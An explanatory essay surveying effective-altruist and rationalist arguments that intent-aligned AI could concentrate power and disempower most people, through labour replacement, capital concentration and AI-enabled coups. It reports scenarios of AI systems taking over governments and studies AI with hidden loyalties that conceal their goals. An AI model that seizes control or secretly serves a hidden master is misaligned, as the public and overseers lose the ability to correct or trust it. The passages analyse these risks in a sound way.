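# Why many effective altruists and rationalists expect aligned AI to leave most people without power

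## What is being claimed, and who claims it

AI alignment is research that tries to make artificial intelligence do what people want. The best-known fear about advanced AI is that this research fails, and companies build a system far more capable than any human that pursues goals nobody meant to give it. People then lose control of it and may die. Writers in two overlapping communities, the effective altruists and the rationalists, argue that if the research succeeds, most people could still lose any real say over how their society runs, even with plenty to eat. Companies, governments and armies would own machines that follow orders and can do nearly all useful work, so they would have much less need of other people as workers, soldiers or taxpayers.

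Effective altruism is a movement of people who use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money or working time. It took shape in Oxford around 2010, and its first large concern was global poverty. The philosopher Toby Ord, a central figure in the movement, founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge money to effective charities. Those pledges had passed $1.5 billion by the time Andy Fitch interviewed him about his later work on human survival. Many effective altruists have since turned to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are a main moral priority today, and from there to AI. They debate in public on the EA Forum. One of their organisations, 80,000 Hours (roughly the number of hours in a career), advises people on which problems to work on. Its *Extreme power concentration* places the concentration of power through AI among the world's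 most pressing problems, though takeover by AI systems themselves still ranks first. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) describes a smaller non-profit that studies the transition to a world with superintelligent AI and is seeking money for work against AI-enabled coups. *The next decades will plausibly be completely insane* mentions that Will MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, works there. Forethought sees itself as continuing the work of defunct institutes such as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

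The rationalist community grew up around LessWrong, a discussion site that Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009 to help people reason better. Its members write about probability, decision theory and, increasingly, AI. Yudkowsky had earlier co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which spent much of its history on the theory of alignment. MIRI's leaders expect superintelligence to kill everyone if companies build it with methods like today's. The rationalist and effective altruist communities share many members and much of their vocabulary, and writers often post the same essay on both communities' forums. Neither community has an official position on who would hold power in a world with aligned AI.

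### Aligned with whom

The word "aligned" has at least two senses in this writing, and people don't always keep them separate. An AI has *intent alignment* if it reliably does what the people controlling it want, whoever they are. *Extreme power concentration a map and research directions*, a LessWrong post, begins by supposing an AI that "reliably does what its operators want", then explains why the author would still worry. The more ambitious idea is an AI aligned with humanity as a whole. MIRI's best-known proposal for this is called coherent extrapolated volition, in which the AI would act on what people would jointly want if they knew more and had thought for longer. In the argument about power, "aligned" on its own means intent alignment.

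Suppose a president's army consists of autonomous drones and vehicles. Engineers have solved intent alignment and trained the machines to obey him. He loses an election and orders them to close parliament. The machines interpret the order as he means it, carry it out without side effects he would dislike, and stop when he tells them to. This meets the standard of intent alignment, but a malfunction would have been better for the voters.

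80,000 Hours warns of a case like this, in which developers train military AI to be loyal to a head of state instead of the rule of law. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, presents a similar story as a design problem in "Hard cases for AI behavioural design", an October 2026 article in Forethought's *ForeWord*. His fictional General Rennick tells a military AI that foreign spies have compromised the civilian government, and orders it to secure the Capitol, the White House and the Pentagon. The problem is whether the AI should obey. Unlike a gun, a system that can judge whether an order is lawful could refuse an unlawful one, if its designers built it to do so. The designers, or whoever instructs them, therefore have to decide whom it serves and when it refuses.

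Better engineering does not remove this choice. *Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards* derives the point from the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an AI of any level of intelligence can have almost any goal. A method that could direct an AI towards everyone's flourishing could also direct it towards anything else, so some person or group will make a decision about everyone's future. *The default outcome for aligned AGI still looks pretty bad* praises coherent extrapolated volition but doubts that the people in control would pick it over their own interests. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) Readers of that post disagreed about how much harder it is to build an AI that serves everybody than one that serves a single person. One replied that it is no harder, since both need the same skill at interpreting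 human wishes. Another thought it would be easier, because shared human values are better documented and steadier than one individual's wishes. If either is right, the obstacle to building an AI that serves everybody is mostly political.

The ambiguity of "aligned" also explains some statements that seem to contradict the expectation. According to the EA Forum post *We're all in this together*, everyone dies if engineers learn to build superintelligence before they learn to align it, and everyone gets utopia if they learn to build an aligned one first. The promise of utopia is close to true by definition if "aligned" means "serving all of humanity", but if it means intent alignment, the argument is missing a reason for the people in charge to share.

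### Four outcomes

Discussions of AI risk mix together several bad endings that differ in who is left in charge.

| Outcome | What happens | Who holds power afterwards | Can ordinary people live well? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Every human dies | No human; possibly AI systems | No |
| AI takeover | AI systems seize control against the wishes of the people who built or run them | AI systems | Only if the goals of those systems happen to allow it |
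| Extreme power concentration | A small group comes to make all the important decisions about the future, without effective checks | That group, through the AI it commands | Yes, if the group permits it |
| Gradual disempowerment | Institutions stop needing people, who lose influence step by step without anyone planning it | Institutions that run largely on AI, perhaps with nobody in particular in charge | Yes, for as long as the institutions keep providing for them |

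*One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) covers AI takeover. It presents Paul Christiano's lectures on how a swarm of AI agents might overthrow a government. Alignment has failed in that scenario, since nobody in control wanted the overthrow. A takeover might end in extinction or leave people alive with no influence. Neither extreme power concentration nor gradual disempowerment requires alignment to fail, so the expectation about *aligned* AI concerns these two.

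These categories are less distinct than a table makes them look. Davidson, quoted in *Extreme power concentration a map and research directions*, compares takeover by AI with takeover by people and finds nearly the same sequence. In both, humanity develops superhuman AI and the AI seizes power. The difference is whether a misaligned AI keeps that power or a small group that controls the AI receives it. *New 80k problem profile*, the EA Forum post announcing the 80,000 Hours profile, reports that some colleagues see little point in the distinction, because a real takeover might involve both ambitious humans and ambitious AIs, and they think most of the value of the future would be lost whichever won. The post also reports disagreements about the size of the ruling group (one person or thousands with unchecked power), whether the most likely culprit is the head of an AI company or a head of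 state, and whether anyone has to be aiming at power in the first place.

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, told Zershaaneh Qureshi in an interview for 80,000 Hours that a small elite could gain control of the world's political and economic decisions gradually as well as by a coup. Power concentration and gradual disempowerment can therefore both happen slowly, and they differ in whether identifiable people end up making the decisions.

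80,000 Hours defines extreme power concentration as a small number of people making *all* of the important decisions about the future. It accepts that a successful coup, even in the most powerful country, would fall short of this, because no single government decides everything today. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, require that AI enable one actor or a few to acquire power, that they use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and that the arrangement entrench itself so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A clique that ran the whole world for ten years and then fell would meet the 80,000 Hours definition but not theirs. The difference affects what counts as evidence, because people who observe a coup or a monopoly learn little from it about whether anyone could ever undo it. A practically irreversible state of this kind is called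 lock-in.

### Comfort without power

Stead and Hobbs, adapting a definition from the sociologist Max Weber, say an actor has power to the extent that it can bring about the results it prefers, even when other people resist. This definition covers both power-to, the ability to produce an effect, and power-over, the ability to make somebody do what they do not want to do, which *Extreme power concentration a map and research directions* treats separately. AI could greatly increase power-to for almost everyone while most people lose whatever power-over they had. A person with a good AI doctor and an AI architect can do things that no medieval king could, but may still have no way to influence the owners of the data centre that both run on. These writers use "disempowerment" to mean the loss of any real say over the decisions that shape one's society, which is compatible with a very pleasant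 life.

Suppose a woman receives the equivalent of $500,000 a year from a fund that the owners of an AI company control. She is rich by any past standard, but she has almost no power. She has no vote on the fund, nobody needs her work, and the owners could stop the payments at any time and change any law that forbade it. Her welfare now depends on their continued goodwill.

One commenter on *The default outcome for aligned AGI still looks pretty bad* thinks the most likely result of aligned AI is something like "universe-poverty", in which most people get material abundance through some form of basic income but no share in the stars and galaxies that an advanced civilisation could use. The commenter expects the owners to pay for this, unless they are outright sadists, because the cost to them is negligible. 80,000 Hours agrees that people could be materially well off, but only if the powerful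 chose to allow it. It also suggests, without much confidence, that rulers who felt perfectly secure would have less reason to repress anybody.

Part of the complaint is that people without power have no insurance if a generous ruler changes his mind or leaves his position to someone worse. 80,000 Hours adds that unchecked rulers have committed many of history's worst atrocities, that on some philosophical views a say in one's own government has value in itself, and that a narrow ruling group would carry a narrow set of values into the future. It calls these specific arguments more "brittle" than the plain intuition that a handful of people should not control the future. *New 80k problem profile*, a post by the profile's writer, appeals to common sense and a dislike of how a universe with one dominant actor feels, and admits that this is "very woolly". A commenter there rejects nearly all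 of the complaint, arguing that people get less and less from each additional luxury. With galaxies to divide, even fairly selfish owners would run out of things to want for themselves, and their mild altruism would decide what happens to the rest. This is a serious reply about welfare, but most people would still have no power.

Power is already unevenly spread. 80,000 Hours counts almost six billion people in countries without free and fair elections, and over 800 million who live on less than $3 a day, but it also points out that no company earns as much as 1% of world output. The fear is that most people would lose the power they have now, including people who have no vote but whose rulers still need their labour and obedience.

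### A kind of existential catastrophe

Effective altruists organise much of their thinking about the far future around existential risk. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" (quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*), and an existential risk as a risk that threatens such destruction. This definition covers more than extinction, which is what outsiders often take the term to mean. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) divides existential catastrophes by what humanity gets locked into: extinction, the loss of civilisation with no way to rebuild it, or what he calls an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but is "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value".

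An oligarchy can fit that last description if it is permanent and forfeits most of what humanity could have achieved. A junta that lasts forty years doesn't fit, however cruel it is, because it ends. An oligarchy that keeps people comfortable is harder to classify. The commenter who foresaw universe-poverty thought it would waste humanity's cosmic potential, because the owners would spend their galaxies on showing off to one another. Somebody who expects wise and generous owners could deny that any catastrophe had happened. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) avoids this dispute by listing permanent human disempowerment as an endpoint separate from extinction and collapse, and it allows that people could survive and prosper materially in that state. But it defines disempowerment as humanity's loss of influence over its own course, which fits rule by machines better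 than rule by ten people, since in the second case some humans still have all the influence.

A writer who warns of extinction and one who warns of permanent oligarchy can both be talking about existential risk. They differ in which kind they emphasize.

People who expect aligned AI to leave most people without power differ widely in how confident they are. *The default outcome for aligned AGI still looks pretty bad* states its conclusion in its title. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a scenario called *AI 2040* in July 2026. According to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026), *AI 2040* holds that success at alignment would leave a handful of people, or even one person, in control of the world's only army of superintelligences. Kokotajlo's underlying reason, as he told Luisa Rodriguez, is that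 whoever controls all the AIs "does not need humans". 80,000 Hours is more guarded, and calls extreme concentration of power likely enough to be very concerning but far from guaranteed. Similar reasoning also appears outside these communities. In *These Parchment Barriers*, the opening essay of a blog by OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, Dean Ball argues that political power has always depended on the cooperation of large numbers of soldiers, officials and taxpayers, and that AI may end that dependence.

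Whether the expectation is well founded depends on whether AI really would remove the need for most people's cooperation, and on whether laws, elections and rival powers would hold if it did. Another question is why the communities gave these futures less attention than extinction, when their definition of existential risk was wide enough to include permanent oligarchy. A commenter from the funder Coefficient (formerly Open Philanthropy) observed under *New 80k problem profile* that the communities have historically focused on misaligned AI. The commenter rated the risk from concentrated human power as equal or greater, and was unsure that the earlier choice had held up.

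## The argument from the end of human labour

Kokotajlo's remark that whoever controls all the AIs "does not need humans" rests on an older thought about why the powerful have ever needed them. *The benevolence of the butcher*, an early statement of it on LessWrong, starts from the market economy since the industrial revolution, in which machines multiply what a worker can produce but still need the worker. Its author worries that people who expect AGI to follow the same pattern are extrapolating from a world whose critical assumptions will no longer hold. In steps, the argument goes like this:

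1. Rulers and firms need ordinary people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials.
2. This need gives ordinary people bargaining power. They can strike, emigrate, refuse to pay or refuse to shoot, and the people at the top lose something when they do.
3. Labour-replacing AI, meaning AI and robots that do nearly all paid work as well as people and more cheaply, removes the need.
4. Votes, property and other formal rights are insecure once the people who hold them have nothing to bargain with.

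If all four hold, most people will live on whatever the controllers of AI choose to give them. Better alignment strengthens the argument, because owners whose machines sometimes refused orders would still need people to carry out those orders.

Rudolf Laine, who blogs as L Rudolf L, argued in "Capital, AGI, and Human Ambition" that money will matter more after AGI, though many people expect it to stop mattering. A revised version of the essay is now a chapter of Drago and Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). Rich people currently have trouble turning money into results because they need talented people, who are rare, hard to recognise and often unwilling to work for money. A mathematician, for example, may care more about elegance than salary. An AI mathematician will work on anything, and whoever can pay for the chips can run as many copies as they like.

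The same change closes the routes by which people without money have risen. A venture fund could launch hundreds of AI-run companies without looking for founders, and human achievement in the hard sciences may end within a few years. Laine thinks politics might stay open longest, since voters may want a human. He also cites *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality, for the claim that large reductions in inequality have come from total war, revolution, state collapse and plague, and almost never from deliberate policy. Whoever holds capital when labour-replacing AI arrives would therefore keep a permanent advantage. In his best case, society resembles a richer and more unequal Norway, where everybody lives well but nobody can rise, and status comes from family connections, such as an uncle who once worked at OpenAI. This claim that society may become static is separate from the claim about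 bargaining power, because a static society could still look after everyone generously.

The rest of *The Intelligence Curse* is about incentives. Drago and Laine think that states and companies look after people for two reasons: people yield a return, through taxes or profits, and they can affect who stays in charge, for instance by voting. A government that taxes wages gains from a good school because educated workers earn more, but one that taxes data centres, like one that lives on oil, gets no such return. Firms would replace their staff gradually, without an overall plan. They would first hire fewer juniors, then dismiss the ones they had, then begin dismissing managers, and a few boards might finally replace the chief executive. At each step, a firm that held back would risk losing to a competitor that didn't. Drago and Laine list things that could slow this down, including regulation,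 unions and sceptical bosses, and they deny that the outcome is inevitable. They want developers to build AI that makes people more productive and answers to individual users, and they want stronger democratic institutions.

Dean Ball's September 2026 essay for OpenAI's blog, which gives his own views rather than the company's, extends the argument to force. He quotes David Hume's observation that rulers have nothing to support them but opinion. A king who wants to put down a revolt needs soldiers willing to obey him and people willing to pay the taxes that fund them. Autonomous weapons could replace the soldiers, and data centres could supply the revenue. The modern state came out of a long bargain between rulers, owners and the people, and Ball fears that the people may then have little or no say. He thinks they could lose their agency even while elections continued. He wants rival powers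 to check one another, as the American Founders did, but he doesn't want power spread as thinly as possible, because a world in which any individual could easily harm millions would have its own problems.

### The ceiling on wages

Economists can write labour-replacing AI into a very simple model of production:

Y = F(K, L + A)

Here Y is output, K is capital such as buildings and machinery, L is hours of human work, and A is AI work, measured by the hours of human work it can replace. The key assumption, expressed by the plus sign, is that human and AI work are perfect substitutes, meaning that a firm can swap an hour of one for an hour of the other and produce exactly as much. A profit-seeking firm will therefore pay no more for an hour of human work than for an hour of AI work. If an hour of AI work costs c, the wage w cannot exceed c.

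Suppose a bookkeeper earns $30 an hour and an AI becomes able to do her job for $2 an hour, all costs included. She can keep the job if she accepts $2 or less, which is at most $4,000 for a 2,000-hour year. If she works 50% faster than the AI, she can ask for at most $3. Retraining won't help if AI can also do the next job for $2, and a strike would only make her employer switch sooner. Drago and Laine give a less extreme example, in which an AI replaces a junior employee for $10,000 a year, or about $5 an hour. By their figures, that job now costs at least $50,000 a year.

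The equation allows the ceiling on wages to fall below what a person needs to stay alive. Matthew Barnett argues in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that this could happen if AI can do every task, including physical ones, and some essential input such as land cannot expand as fast as the supply of artificial workers. The owners of that input would then collect more and more of the output. People need food and AI systems don't, so competition can push pay below the human minimum. Drago and Laine quote Barnett's guess that there is roughly a one-in-three chance of this before 2045, and two in three before 2125. They also cite modelling by the economists Korinek and Suh in which wages plummet by default. In another of Korinek and Suh's scenarios, the share of tasks that only people can do falls sharply and then stops falling, and wages drop but later recover. Wages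 can therefore depend heavily on whether some of these tasks remain.

The best-known reply from economics is comparative advantage, David Ricardo's point that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs him, because typing would take time away from surgery. The programmer Fernando Borretti, whose *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* is otherwise pessimistic, allows that people might keep productive niches for this reason. He asks somebody to argue rigorously that they will.

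The answer depends on how scarce AI is. Suppose an AI system can earn $500 in an hour by designing drugs, or complete ten tax returns in the same time. Nobody will use it for tax returns at less than $50 each, so a person who finishes one return an hour can earn up to $50. This is consistent with the ceiling, because the AI does the same work in a tenth of an hour, which costs $50. But if manufacturers can add capacity at a cost of $2 per hour of use, they will keep adding it until an hour earns about $2 in any use. Ten tax returns then cost about $2, and the person earns about 20 cents an hour. Both sides would still gain from the trade, as Ricardo argued, but the person's wage might not be enough to live on. Comparative advantage could protect wages during a long shortage of chips and electricity, but only until the shortage ended.

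People may also want humans to provide some goods and services. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, accept that machines might never take some jobs, such as performing as an athlete. Their argument requires only that machine-made alternatives be good enough that buyers don't shift their spending to the human versions as everything else gets cheap. If buyers did shift, or if people remained a bottleneck for some other important good, demand for labour would soar and labour's share of income might even rise. Ben Thompson, responding to them in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, sees large potential in content but concedes that this might be wishful thinking. Borretti expects little work to remain beyond a few jobs that provide a human face, and doctors kept on to take the blame when the AI makes a mistake.

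Even if he underrates these jobs, they would give people much less bargaining power than the old ones. A strike by priests, footballers and baristas would annoy their customers, but it would not stop an army, and it would bankrupt the state only if such work made up so much of the economy that the state depended on taxing it. Bargaining power depends on labour's share of production, which can shrink while wages stay high. If people supply 1% of all the work in the economy at the same hourly rate as the machines, they receive 1% of the pay, and a strike by every human worker would remove 1% of the work.

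### A large gift

People who lose their wages need not become poor. The International Monetary Fund recently put world output at about $120 trillion a year, and the United Nations puts the population at about 8.3 billion, so output per person is roughly $14,500. Suppose that AI raises output tenfold, to $1,200 trillion, and that the owners hand over 1% of it. Shared equally, that $12 trillion a year would give each person about $1,450, or $4 a day. This would more than double the income of anyone who now lives on less than $3 a day, though an American who had lost a salary couldn't live on it. If output grew a hundredfold instead, the same 1% would give each person about $14,500 a year, equal to current output per person.

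After the tenfold growth and the 1% transfer, the owners would still have almost ten times today's world output. But the recipients would have no more control over the payment than the woman with $500,000 a year has over her fund. An employer who stops paying wages loses the workers' labour, but owners who stopped this payment would save $12 trillion a year without losing anything they use.

It is also optimistic to assume that a basic income would be paid worldwide. Drago and Laine point out that states would find it hard to extend one to foreigners, and that many governments already have high debts. They cite modelling in which the explosive growth needed to pay for such an income arrives only with general-purpose robots, which they expect later than AI that can do office work. Office workers could therefore lose their jobs some years before governments can afford to support them.

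Autor and Thompson (2026) raise a similar worry in *Beyond Job Displacement*. They say AI might end the scarcity of labour, though they don't expect it to end scarcity in general. They think the end of labour scarcity would endanger democratic stability as well as the distribution of income.

### Who would own the machines

The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow without limit unless wars or spendthrift heirs shrink large fortunes, because the rich save more of their income and earn higher returns on their savings. Trammell and Patel think this has not been true so far but probably will be in the future.

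He was wrong, in their view, because capital has needed workers. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. As the rich accumulate hammers, the return on each one falls and hands become more valuable, so wages rise. Trammell and Patel compare the rich to a few families who own every well in a desert. If they all dig more wells, water gets so cheap that their combined income falls and everybody else benefits. Economists call capital and labour gross complements when more capital shrinks capital's share of income, and gross substitutes when more capital raises it. The evidence suggests that they have been complements in the past. Capital's share in developed countries has mostly stayed between 20% and 40%, and a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States.

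Once machines can work without people, extra capital keeps its value as it accumulates. In the equation above, capital owners can buy A. Labour's share of income then shrinks towards zero, and almost everything eventually goes to whoever started with the most capital and saved the most of it. Trammell and Patel don't say when this will happen, but they cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers whose median estimate for the automation of all human work was just after 2100, with a 25% chance by 2058.

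If everyone owned an equal share of the machines, everyone would receive the income that goes to owners. This argument for broad share ownership is logically sound, but ownership today is far from equal. By Trammell and Patel's figures, the richest 1% of Americans own 54% of the public stock that households hold, and the poorer half own 1%. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt. The poorer half hold about half of their wealth in property, usually a home, and a cheap house is not useful for automated production. Start-ups, which may gain most from AI, mainly belong to founders and large investors while they stay private.

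The Gini coefficient is a common measure of income inequality. It is 0 when everybody has the same income and 1 when one person has all of it. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel suggest that the coefficient in an automated economy might settle at about 0.95 even if everybody then saved at the same rate and earned the same return, and that it would be higher if the rich saved more and earned higher returns. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which has been importing machinery for underused workers.

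Their remedy is a steep, progressive and global tax on capital. They think automation makes such a tax easier to justify, because governments would no longer have to let people keep large rewards to encourage hard work. But automation also makes the tax harder to collect. Suppose an investor has equal holdings in two countries, and when one raises its tax, the investor puts all new investment in the other. At a 5% return, it would take about a decade for the low-tax country to hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax one. At a 100% return, which is conceivable in an economy of self-building factories, it would take a year at most. In the meantime, the tax haven may have grown too powerful for anyone to sanction.

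In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Economic Forces, 2026), the economist Brian Albrecht examines two of these claims, that labour's share will fall to zero and that a global capital tax is essentially the only way to contain inequality. He complains that the essay and the debate around it conflate several questions, including how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out, and who ultimately pays a tax. These questions do need separating, because labour's share could fall to zero without any income inequality if everyone owned the same amount of capital.

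### Law, votes and the "permanent underclass"

A popular version of this argument in Silicon Valley holds that people have only a few years left to get rich before joining the "permanent underclass". Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, has complained that the idea ignores law and institutions. The state defines and enforces property rights, and voters have some say over the state, so an owner of robots needs the support of both.

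The claim that formal rights are insecure without bargaining power is the weakest of the four premises. Retired people in rich democracies do little paid work and fight in no wars, yet governments mostly treat them well. But those governments still depend on the retirees' working children, and no country has yet had a whole population in the retirees' position. The LessWrong post *Against the permanent underclass* offers a more hopeful example in the West's industrial workers, who were miserable but escaped the underclass by gaining political power through unions and strikes. However, strikes work by withholding labour, so the example supports the view that workers gained political power because they were needed.

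*It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Scott Alexander's reply to Laine on Astral Codex Ten, gives eight reasons to doubt that inequality would last forever. One is that governments may act before the machines are all-powerful. They could require AI systems to obey the government over the company that built them, or there could be so many rival AI owners that no coalition could overthrow the state. Voters who tolerate rich people today because capitalism makes the economy grow might be less patient with immortal plutocrats who do no work. If they taxed wealth heavily enough that fortunes grew more slowly than the economy, everybody would end up equal in the long run. Alexander calls this outcome pretty likely. He would also like the US government to check whether the written rules for AI models put the parent company or the government first.

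His other reasons are more speculative. Three thousand billionaires cannot settle the galaxy by themselves, so they would have to attract colonists by treating them well or fill it with their own descendants. Someone who invested half of one year's $50,000 basic income and earned a thousandfold return would have $25 million, so the main divide in wealth might be between people alive early enough to invest and those born later. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, also on Astral Codex Ten, he jokes that the worst case for his anxious readers is owning a terraformed moon in a galaxy that belongs to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has pledged a tenth of his wealth to the less fortunate. These are good answers to the fear of poverty, but the moon's owners would still have depended on Amodei's generosity.

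Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive the end of human labour, but that nobody should assume it will. They argue that power can come from being necessary for production or from being able to destroy, and that destructive ability may remain widespread. For example, an unemployed worker might know how to engineer a virus. They compare political power to physical fitness, which people once got from manual work and now go to a gym for, and suggest that people will have to maintain their political power deliberately. They think it is hopeless to try to steer technology so that labour stays a bottleneck forever, which is close to what Drago and Laine want. If someone can build machines that replace humans, however expensive, rising wages will eventually make those machines profitable.

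A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* objected in a comment on the essay that engineered viruses mostly threaten humans and do little to a state that runs on machines. If the threat did work, it would give the state a reason to keep its population small and under guard. The commenter added that the state currently depends on human minds through its police, soldiers, officials and elections, and expected this dependence to weaken at about the same time as labour's share of income falls. This seems the stronger side of the exchange, because poor people's ability to cause a massacre is a weak basis for parliamentary government. However, the comment does not show that institutions will fail, and Alexander's point about early action still stands, since governments could decide whom the machines obey while they still depend on human officials and voters.

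### Whether capital protects its owners

People racing to escape the underclass assume that shares in AI companies will keep them safe. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), Beren Millidge doubts even the more benign hope that humanity as a whole could live off its investments like a landed aristocracy. He notes that the actual aristocracy entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of politics, but became a minor force within a century or two.

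New wealth came from factories and railways, whose founders often began with a small loan and reinvested the profits, so landowners had few chances to buy in. Someone who holds an index fund today misses most start-ups in the same way. Landlords also knew what a field would yield but not how much a factory would earn, so they could not set a rent that captured all the gains. If existing owners lost 1% of their share of the economy to newcomers in each round of growth, their share would halve after 69 rounds. Millidge thinks that incumbents today probably capture less than half of new value, and at half per round their share would fall below 1% after seven rounds. Faster growth makes the rounds shorter. Investors also know much less than managers about the companies they own, and would understand a company run by AI even less. He still expects most people to live better than now during a transition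 of decades or centuries, and thinks human political power may outlast human economic power.

Much of this depends on AI agents that hold property and act for themselves. An AI that reliably serves its owner hands over whatever it earns. Millidge partly concedes this, since he proposes building only agents that are strictly aligned to human instructions and sees little economic reason to build agents that aren't. Even with aligned AI, wealth can still move in the way he describes, from today's savers to the founders and managers of firms that nobody has heard of yet. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* replied that aristocrats were individuals with different interests, and that some became industrialists and made a lot of money. This may reassure investors who can move their money quickly, but most people's savings are in a pension or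 a house.

Borretti applies the argument from labour to the owners themselves. If rights are insecure for people with nothing to bargain with, so are the owners' property rights. The shareholders of a fully automated company do no work and command no soldiers, and their wealth is an entry in a government database. If a war broke out and the state wanted their factories, they could sue, but the state could arrest them and take the factories anyway. A government that did this today would suffer for it later, because the people who run companies and laboratories would stop working hard if they expected the state to take the proceeds. With aligned AI, the state would avoid this problem because the AI would go straight back to work for its new owner.

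Laine expects whoever holds capital at the transition to keep a permanent advantage, and Borretti thinks the advantage won't last. Which of them is right depends on who controls the police and the weapons. Borretti rejects the objection that the rich already control the state, arguing that they have far less political power than people suppose and that no state will let a company own autonomous weapons. His case is convincing for a retired engineer with a large holding in Anthropic, but weaker for the head of a company whose systems run the ministries and the air force, because those systems may follow the company's orders over the government's.

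## The argument that a few people could seize power

A company executive, president or general who controlled the AI systems running the ministries and the air force could try to replace the government. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that such an attempt could succeed even in an established democracy, and that one person might be able to carry it out alone.

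The argument's central premise is that a would-be dictator is limited by depending on other people, the same dependence that gives ordinary people their bargaining power. Any soldier or official can refuse an order or warn the public about it. A ruler who could replace them all with AI would escape this limit.

Davidson explained the military side to Daniel Filan in episode 46 of *AXRP* (2025), Filan's podcast about AI risk. He drew on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which treats a coup as a contest over expectations. Soldiers don't want to fight one another, so in a crisis they side with whoever they think will win. American soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect other soldiers to be loyal too, so a president who asked them to keep him in office illegally would probably get very little help. If he had obedient autonomous weapons, he wouldn't need the soldiers' help.

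The argument concerns AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as strategy, weapons development and hacking. The AI available when Forethought published the report in April 2025 was far less capable. The report estimates that by 2030 an AI company could run between one and ten billion copies of such an AI, each working about five times as many hours as a person. This assumes that AI will by then need no more computation than a human brain does for the same work, and nobody knows whether it will. But even a thousandth of the low estimate would be equivalent to five million workers, compared with the 1.5 million people it takes to run Amazon by 80,000 Hours' count.

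### Whom the machines would obey

Forethought identifies three risk factors: AI that is loyal to one leader, AI with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the most capable systems.

The report doesn't expect AI to be loyal to one leader by default, since there would be pressure for government systems to follow the law. But leaders have legitimate authority to give orders, and even those with no plans to seize power have an interest in obedient systems. In one of the report's invented examples, developers train military robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without making clear which takes priority when the two conflict. During a war scare, nobody may take the time to settle this. Davidson told AXRP that a plotter could succeed with the loyalty of a tenth of the robots if the rest did nothing, so keeping most of them out of a constitutional crisis wouldn't be enough to prevent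 a coup.

An AI system with a hidden loyalty would appear to serve an institution while advancing someone else's interests. Forethought thinks the heads of leading AI companies are the most likely to create such a system, especially once AI has replaced the employees who might have noticed. Hidden loyalties are the most speculative risk factor. Researchers have trained models to conceal their goals, but in 2025 the deception was basic and easy to discover, and detection methods will improve too. But outside auditors may have much weaker AI than the company they are inspecting.

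A few people could gain exclusive access to the most advanced AI because fewer organisations can afford to develop it, or because a government merges those organisations into a single project. Fewer people inside each organisation may also have full access, as managers restrict dangerous capabilities and AI takes over the work of the researchers who now use them. An executive could end up with sole control of an enormous superhuman workforce. When the report appeared, no rule required companies to tell the public what their internal systems could do.

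These conditions make one another worse. Someone with sole access to the best AI could use its advice to make other AI systems loyal to him, and systems with a hidden loyalty could work well for him and badly for his opponents. After a successful coup, the new ruler could replace even his closest allies with AI, so anyone invited to join the plot would have a strong reason to refuse. But the plotter would also need far fewer accomplices than past plotters did.

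### What a three-month lead is worth

All this is more dangerous if one developer is far ahead of the others, though none is now. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. She argues that a gap of a few months could matter far more in an intelligence explosion, the very fast progress that might follow once AI does the research that improves AI.

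Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Company A is three months ahead of Company B, and "capability" means the amount of skilled work that a company's AI can do in a day. The ratio between the two companies is

A / B = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

If company A is three months ahead of company B and capability doubles every twelve months, A's lead is a quarter of a doubling. Its AI does about 19% more work than B's (2^0.25 ≈ 1.19), which customers might barely notice. If capability doubles every month, the same lead is three doublings, and A's AI does eight times as much work as B's. B will still reach A's present level in three months, but by then A's AI will again be doing eight times as much work as B's.

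If the doubling time keeps shrinking, the ratio keeps growing. With a doubling every two weeks, the same three-month lead would give a ratio of about 64. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes this effect for economic growth: when growth rates rise, a small initial lead becomes proportionally larger, even if everyone is on the same growth path. But if progress levels off, B catches up three months later, so A benefits from its lead only if it does something lasting before then.

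Cotra's argument depends on a difference in the quality of work as well as the quantity. An eightfold advantage in quantity alone wouldn't defeat a government, since many large firms have eight times the staff of their competitors and pose no military threat. She expects people to rely more and more on AI for protection against AI, as the police need cars to catch criminals in cars. If one company's system became vastly more powerful than all the others, no other system could protect anyone from it, and the police and the armed forces would have to depend on that company. If the company had trained its AI to obey the chief executive, the government would in effect be employing foreign agents. The company could also keep its best AI to itself and perhaps develop weapons that threatened the US military. Cotra thinks a company a few months ahead at the right moment would have a good chance of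 gaining such a lead, but she stresses that this depends on how fast progress becomes.

### Money and information

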